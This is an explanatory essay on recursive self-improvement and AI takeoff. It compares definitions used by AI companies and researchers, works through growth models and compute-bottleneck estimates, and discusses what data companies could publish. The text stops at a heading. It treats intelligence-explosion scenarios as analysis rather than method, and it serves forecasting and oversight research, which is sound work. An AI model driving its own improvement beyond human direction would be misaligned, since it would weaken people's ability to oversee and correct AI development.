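# Recursive self-improvement without a public reference case: the evidence on AI takeoff

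## What recursive self-improvement means and what would count as a reference case

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. It attracts interest mostly because it could speed up AI progress. If every new system shortens the work of making the next, years of advances might arrive in months. Takeoff is the usual name for the course and speed of progress once AI does much of this work, and economists, philosophers and forecasters have written mathematical models of it. Researchers would normally test such a model against a reference case, a documented instance that has already run its course, but nobody has published one for recursive self-improvement. The available evidence consists of partial cases and company statements, which are hard to weigh because people mean quite different things by the term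 "recursive self-improvement".

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The claim about design follows more or less from the definition, but the explosion does not. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better than its maker at AI research as well as at everything else. Even then, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an explosion may not follow if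 improvements become harder to find or some other input to the research runs short. The outcome therefore depends on the relative size of several effects, and Good had no measurements of any of them.

### Three meanings of one term

The narrowest current usage comes from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, they apply the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", they write, and they do not regard it as inevitable. They report that Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They think AI will most likely automate much of AI development while humans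 continue to set the direction. That would not meet their definition of recursive self-improvement, however fast development went.

Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. It applies whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also covers every outcome, including a modest speed-up and gains that quickly fizzle out.

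Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because they find its usage so inconsistent. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up when outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power, stop growing. This is a separate question from how much of the work AI does. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could slow because good ideas had become scarce, and progress at a laboratory with a fixed human staff could accelerate if better AI raised the staff's output enough.

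Writers also use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for something that could actually happen, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

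OpenAI's September 2026 description of how its researchers work shows how far the definitions differ. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent here is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own.) People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

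This clearly meets Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement but clearly doesn't meet Favaro and Clark's, because people direct the work. We can't tell from these facts whether it amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, because we would have to know how progress would have gone without the extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in a very rough calculation from public data, that the feedback in AI research in general is strengthening but still too weak to sustain itself.

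By the same distinction, Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements from June 2026 can both be true. Anthropic said "not there yet", while OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". The proposal explained RSI as AI development that AI itself accelerates, which is close to Ord's sense. OpenAI has not kept to this loose sense. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", which places RSI in the future. On the same day, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI".

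OpenAI also aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By its own measurements, it met that goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. The company could therefore reach its 2028 goal and still not have what Favaro and Clark mean.

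### What goes into AI progress

Separating AI's contribution from that of other inputs requires a list of those inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues give a useful one. The inputs' growth rates matter as much as the inputs themselves, because most have been growing quickly at the same time.

Human labour means the researchers and engineers. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

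AI labour is research work done by AI systems. Its quality depends on how capable the systems are, and its quantity depends on inference compute, the computing power used to run existing models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets spent on AI labour, even though it is the central input in recursive self-improvement.

Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. It is easy to overlook, but by one estimate it made up 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with only 10% going to the final training of models.

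Training compute is what goes into that final training. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Models learn from data, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train models on problems where a computer can check their attempts, but nobody knows how widely this method will work.

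These inputs combine in two stages. First, human labour, AI labour and experiment compute produce better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a method that gets the same result with half the compute doubles it. Second, algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data produce a more capable model, which then provides AI labour for the first stage. This feedback is the loop in recursive self-improvement. A shortage at any point can weaken the whole loop. For example, a thousand highly capable AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

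### How to tell whether a model is better

Three yardsticks recur in the evidence.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Combining tests is useful because a single test stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to near the ceiling of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, in two years. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI. A point on any such index has no natural meaning, so a steady rise in the score does not necessarily mean a steady rise in usefulness for research.

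METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Anthropic cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it runs for 12 hours. The measure is easier to picture than an index, but it requires enough long tasks to test models on. METR estimated the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

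Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to follow instructions or use tools. It can be used to track algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much compute it takes to reach a fixed loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. But better prediction does not translate directly into better research, and pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains in later training.

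### A test for a reference case

A usable test should not settle the argument about definitions in advance. The five-part test below therefore does not require humans to be out of the loop or progress to have accelerated. A well-documented case in which the gains petered out would be just as good for checking takeoff models, and would count against some of them.

1. AI did a documented share of the work on a successor system. Feedback by itself is nothing new; as Chan and colleagues observe, better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools. What may be new is how much of the next generation AI produces, so a case needs a figure for that. A share of the code is not enough. Epoch AI divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and when OpenAI sorted its agents' output along these lines, high-level planning was still a minimal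 fraction.

2. The process ran for more than one generation. One round gives one gain, and takeoff models need to know how the gain in each round compares with the gain in the round before. Early rounds can also flatter. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency, and then that source of progress is finished. A statement by OpenAI that Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes shows how little a single round settles: early versions of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped staff to improve the training of later versions. That is one step, inside the development of one model.

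3. Someone recorded the other inputs, so that AI's share can be separated from theirs. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in 2026 as they took up coding agents, but they also had more compute to run them on. Pachocki regards computing power as the main driver of progress over the long run, and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. On that view, a company could get faster just as its staff adopted AI and owe most of the gain to its chips.

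4. The gains reached general capability. AI finds it easiest to improve what a computer can quickly check, and Pachocki concedes that current methods raise easy-to-measure abilities faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop could accelerate on narrow research skills alone, with little effect on what AI can do elsewhere. This part of the test would exclude such a loop, which is a real cost, since it might matter enormously to the company that had it. But the forecasts people most want to check are about AI in general.

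5. Outsiders can check the data. Companies hold nearly all of it, and they have commercial reasons both to advertise their progress and to hide how they made it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out with a majority of its most informative evidence redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, and it is likely to apply to any case good enough to pass the rest of the test.

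As of December 2026, no public case passes all five parts. There are many reports of AI-assisted development. Google, for example, reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, as Chan and colleagues record. Chan and colleagues, who include both Clark and Pachocki, judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's assessment inside Anthropic is probably the closest to a reference case, because METR's staff could look at model performance, training compute and staffing together, as Lorica describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*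 (2026). It fails the last part because most of the evidence that persuaded METR is not public.

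## What takeoff models need to know and what they use instead

A takeoff model needs a number for how much each round of AI improvement helps with the next. Without a reference case to supply it, modellers start from a general equation for how research produces ideas and estimate its terms with data from agriculture, chess programs, company payrolls and small training runs. The equation is short enough to derive in full, which is useful because modest changes in its terms can shift the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

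### The Jones equation and its AI version

Most of the models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which in AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

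Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises, so percentage progress keeps slowing. Jones argued that technology had still grown steadily because the population had grown too.

Now let AI do the research. If A is efficiency, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power, C, times the work that each unit of it yields, so L = C × A. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

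dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent on A has risen by λ because better AI now adds to the research labor that improves AI. C stays constant, on the assumption that new chips arrive much more slowly than software improves.

How A grows depends on whether the exponent 1 + λ − β is below, at or above one. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With an exponent of 0.5, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so A keeps growing but takes longer to double each time. With an exponent of exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. With an exponent of 1.5, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings, including the first, fit into 41 months, at which point A would be infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The serious claim is that such a curve could fit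 for a while, until something outside the equation began to determine the pace of growth.

The exponent is above one exactly when λ is larger than β. Economists often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates if r is above one. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and what now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

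The value of 1.40 for λ is odd, because λ should not be above one if it represents the loss from duplicated effort. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio r lowers β to about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon it does so depends on the individual values of λ and β.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Ord notes that an equation about efficiency describes a growing number of AI workers of the same quality, which is really a labour explosion. Chan and colleagues are frustrated that nobody knows how to weigh efficiency against new abilities, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives each its own term. In its model, better technology yields more AI research per unit of compute and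 shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. But the model leaves out experiment compute, which may matter more than either.

### The loop condition and its calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version, which does not assume that AI labour is simply compute times efficiency. They trace every path by which higher efficiency speeds up the search for further efficiency. They multiply the elasticities along each path and then add up the paths. (An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.) Their basic model has two paths. On the direct one, existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The other runs from efficiency to AI capability and from capability back to research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above one:

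(effect of efficiency on new ideas) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on new ideas) > 1

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new ideas by 0.3%. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, and progress fades. If the same gain in capability instead raises the flow of new ideas by 0.45%, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The AI version of the Jones equation is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop adds λ.

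Cunningham and colleagues also describe slower loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, but they leave these out when they put numbers in. They rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, which gives 1.

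- The response of capability to efficiency comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each 2.7-fold increase in compute goes with about 6.5 more ECI points. They assume that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute.

- The response of research effort to capability is the factor for which they have almost no evidence. They therefore work out how large it would have to be, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

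For the loop to sustain itself, each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. A year's threefold gain in efficiency is worth about seven ECI points, and in the past companies had to triple their research effort to get the next threefold gain. Those seven points would have to provide that tripling without extra staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

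By a rough estimate, each point has raised productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% a point. The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold compounds quickly. Over ten points, 9% a point multiplies productivity by about 2.4 (1.09^10), while 15% multiplies it by about 4.0 (1.15^10). Over all 16 points, meeting the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

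The fourfold figure is weak evidence. It comes from a staff survey in the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Uplift on the tasks people do also overstates the gain to research as a whole, because labour is only one input. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think recent points have been worth more than earlier ones.

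The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and covers only pretraining. For the whole process of developing a model, Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Using the tenfold figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. However, in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year. If so, each unit of effort yields less, and the threshold would be higher.

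The missing factor can also be estimated from spending. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, it equals the share of research spending that goes on AI labour, multiplied by a number for how much capability is worth compared with running more copies. No company has published the share, and older estimates put the second number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI labour would have to take up about half of research spending for the factor to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short.

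### The time each generation takes

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small gain went straight back into research. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

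Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into those four years, a 32-fold gain. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year with no asymptote.

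Larger gains per generation do not produce a vertical asymptote if generation time stays fixed. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the previous score, starting from 2. The scores are 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years, and they eventually outgrow any exponential. But only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so the score is always finite. Shrinking generation times do not always produce an asymptote either. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total duration still grows without limit, so the score remains finite at every date.

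Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that is a tiny part of what makes a better model, and the gains would probably run out quickly. Training time is a harder limit to overcome. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, although developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. Ord guesses that growth would go from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one, and eventually level off.

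This is a strong objection to models that predict infinity, but it does little to answer the worry that progress will be too fast to handle. As Ord also points out, a constant tenfold speed-up would already fit a decade of progress into each year. The objection matters more for interpreting data. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote, so we cannot tell which kind of curve a company is on from a measured speed-up, such as the one METR reports at Anthropic. An elasticity above one over some range is only limited evidence for an explosion, because the condition for one depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached yet.

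### Returns to research, from farming to chess

The best-known estimates of the returns to research come from outside AI. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) studied fields including agriculture, computer hardware and drug development, and found that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research. They estimated r by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains. If a technology improves by 5% a year while research effort grows by 10%, r is 0.5.

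Applying this work to automated AI research means assuming that ideas about AI get harder to find at a similar rate to ideas about crops or drugs, which no one has shown. Chan and colleagues also point out that this work counts research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. A software-only loop adds labour while the stock of chips stays roughly constant, so its returns should be lower than if all the inputs grew together.

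Some borrowed values come from settings even further from AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research in general and needs a weight for thinking relative to physical work and equipment. It uses 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of US research and development spending. That share reflects laboratories where people are paid to do the thinking. It might be very different if thinking became cheap and equipment did not, and the paper acknowledges that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour.

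Software is a closer match. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They measured how much less computing newer versions needed to play as well as older ones, and estimated r at 0.825. At that value, fully automated research on chess engines would gradually slow down. But progress was uneven and jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

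The amount of research that went into Stockfish is also hard to measure. One could count the people working on leading chess engines or everyone working on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. Research obviously has some effect, so the data are often too poor to detect it, let alone to tell an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1.

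Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a more explosive conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above one. They compare growth in the number of human researchers with estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. For language models, one analysis found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). Another found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though this partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

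Applying this to automated research requires assuming that the researchers produced the gains, rather than the rapidly growing supply of chips on which they tested ideas. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower if compute stops growing. They also give reasons r might be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above one. They approximated research labour by counting the different authors publishing papers in each area, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. The various papers are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that it and Eth and Davidson's paper both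 draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The agreement between these two papers should therefore count for little more than one result.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

A shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers to a degree that depends on how well their labour can substitute for experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above one, adding researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance because they can choose experiments more carefully. If σ is below one, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

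In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above one, λ only has to exceed β, as in the earlier condition. If σ is below one, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

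One estimate of σ uses data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two are good substitutes. This approach puts σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

They then changed one assumption, taking the useful input to be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than compute as such. These experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

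Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year implies that research compute was instead nine times training compute. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it puts training compute on both sides of the regression and leaves little variation for wages and prices to explain. In the first version, σ fell from well above one (2.58) to below it (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they called these findings inconclusive.

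Software progress could speed up greatly even if compute is a real bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. At that value, labour and compute are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. Progress could not exceed that pace, but a decade's worth would take four months. If σ were near zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

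The main disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. But if small experiments stop being informative and experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, the same chips can't run more of them, because the algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient in equal proportion. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. However, some of the most important advances in AI would have looked unimpressive in a small test.

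### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models with and without them. Most made little difference, and all the improvements they tested or found in other studies together gave less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

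The missing gain seems to come from inventions that become more valuable with more compute. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, which underlies modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch produced a 352-fold gain at the compute budgets of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplied it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it when measured logarithmically.

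The exact figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Small errors in the measured trends would therefore change the totals considerably. The earlier study also looked for this kind of scale-dependence and judged it negligible, but it fitted curves to published results. Gundlach and colleagues tested for it more directly by training the competing designs side by side.

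If they are right, past software progress is a poor guide to a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, because much of that progress came from giving good algorithms more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency at small scale grows only 1.5-fold a year. Using this rate instead of threefold in their formula raises the threshold from 15% to about 42% a point, whereas the tenfold estimate lowered it to 7%. Published values for this one input therefore give thresholds that differ by a factor of nearly six, and the 9% estimate falls within that range.

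The measured growth rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because mixture of experts gives the same twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer at every size. So a figure such as "threefold a year" may include gains from running an old invention on more chips.

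Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a fixed stock of chips might be less of an obstacle than this implies. Companies may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they needed them as their compute grew. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that made better use of what they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but there is no historical data to test it on, because the leading companies' compute has never stopped growing.

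### What companies could measure

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate now needs experiments more than further analysis of the same weak data. In the most direct experiment, as Cunningham and colleagues propose it, an AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though varying AI labour instead of human labour would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for the company to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help a great deal but doubling the staff alone would barely help, compute is a bottleneck. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people whose job is to divide up these resources.

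Cunningham and colleagues also list figures that they think companies could feasibly publish. These are the most relevant to the equations above.

| Requested measurement | What it would help to estimate | What modellers use now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Outside estimates, from threefold to tenfold a year |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth in human research labour | Total headcount |
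| Spending on experiment compute, by research area and over time | How far compute limits research | Estimates of its share of compute, mostly for single years |
| Spending on inference compute for research | The weight of AI labour in research | No public data |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort | Partial estimates from public filings |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of compute | Whether gains would continue on fixed chips | Extrapolation from small training runs |
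| A randomised trial of the benefit from a more capable model | Research gained per ECI point | Staff surveys of uplift |

They would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces, and how well AI systems do on real training problems on their own. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on many of these indicators to officials and outside auditors. This may be more realistic than publication, since a company could share figures with an auditor that it would never show a competitor.

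Spending on AI labour is probably the most valuable missing figure. It would help show how fast research effort is growing and how much that effort responds to better AI. Companies should be able to calculate it easily from their own records. But even perfect figures would describe research as it works today. As Chan and colleagues note, economists have mostly checked the underlying equations against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far higher rates and far more researchers than any of the data cover.

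## What the absence of a public case does and does not show

AI has helped build better AI for about a decade without setting off an intelligence explosion, which looks like evidence against fast takeoff. Thomas Woodside's *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022) lists early cases in which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo improved by playing against themselves, neural networks designed other neural networks, and networks running on Nvidia chips helped design more efficient chips. Woodside concluded that recursive self-improvement had already begun, in a broad sense that includes cases where humans do most of the work.

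One reader used the list to make an argument about takeoff. A slow model predicts that growth will continue much as it has, which is roughly what we see. A fast model assigns some probability to this outcome and some to an explosion, which has not happened, so it gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the slow model did. By Bayes' rule, the reader argued, we should shift towards the slow model.

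The logic is sound, but the size of the shift depends on how likely an explosion by now was under the fast model. Another reader, who leaned about halfway towards fast takeoff, replied that no such model had predicted an explosion from the minor gains of 2022. A third participant objected that fast models predict fewer useful contributions from AI before takeoff, so each new contribution counts slightly against them. The second reader replied that the two sides disagree about how sharply the curve will bend, and much less about how high it will be beforehand. This reader had spent about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both expected a slower takeoff, and had found it hard to identify anything to bet on in the next five years.

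### Why a fast takeoff could start quietly

Suppose AI does part of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few percent, so a model built on this arithmetic predicts a long period of modest gains before the large ones.

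The same arithmetic is compatible with slow takeoff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some participants expected a boost of perhaps 20% to grow to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold as AI took over the remaining tasks. But AI might never manage the last tasks, or researchers might keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do. These possibilities look much the same early on.

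An explosive process might also be hard to see after it has started. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, rather like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.2, R is 1.25. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and die away if it is below one.

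In Burtsev's model, these effects cannot grow faster than ln(R) divided by the cycle length. With an R of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, they take at least 3.6 years to double, however quickly the researchers work. With an R of 2, they could double in six months. Someone watching benchmark scores for a year or two could easily miss the slower process, even though it is already past the threshold.

### How far the odds should move

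Suppose we start out thinking that a fast and a slow model are equally likely. The fast model gave a 10% chance of a completed public case by December 2026, and the slow model gave 2%. These numbers are purely illustrative. The probabilities of no completed case are then 0.90 and 0.98, and the updated probability of the fast model is:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 47.9%

The absence of a public case is weak evidence against the fast takeoff model, because it was likely under both that model and the alternative. It lowers the probability of the fast model by about two percentage points, from 50% to 48%. A public case would have raised that probability to 83%, because it was five times as likely under the fast model.

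Even this small drop mostly affects models that predict a takeoff both fast and early. A model that predicts a sudden takeoff in 2035 implies almost no chance of a completed case by now, so the absence of one is barely evidence against it.

The absence of a public case would matter more after a date by which one was likely under the fast model. If the chance of a case by the end of 2030 were 70% under the fast model and 5% under the slow model, seeing none by then would lower the fast model's probability from 50% to 24%. Extensive automation without acceleration would be even stronger evidence against the fast model. For example, a company might document that AI had done nearly all its research for several generations, with no increase in the speed of progress. If the chance of that were 5% under the fast model and 40% under the slow model, the fast model's probability would fall from 50%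 to 11%.

These calculations only work if people commit to the probabilities in advance. Toner and colleagues found that both camps rely on assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. For example, a sceptic in 2025 could cite how badly AI models used a mouse and keyboard, and someone expecting fast progress could answer that the models only needed better software tools. If people can reconcile their view with any result this easily, the evidence can't count much against it.

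### Three reasons for seeing no case

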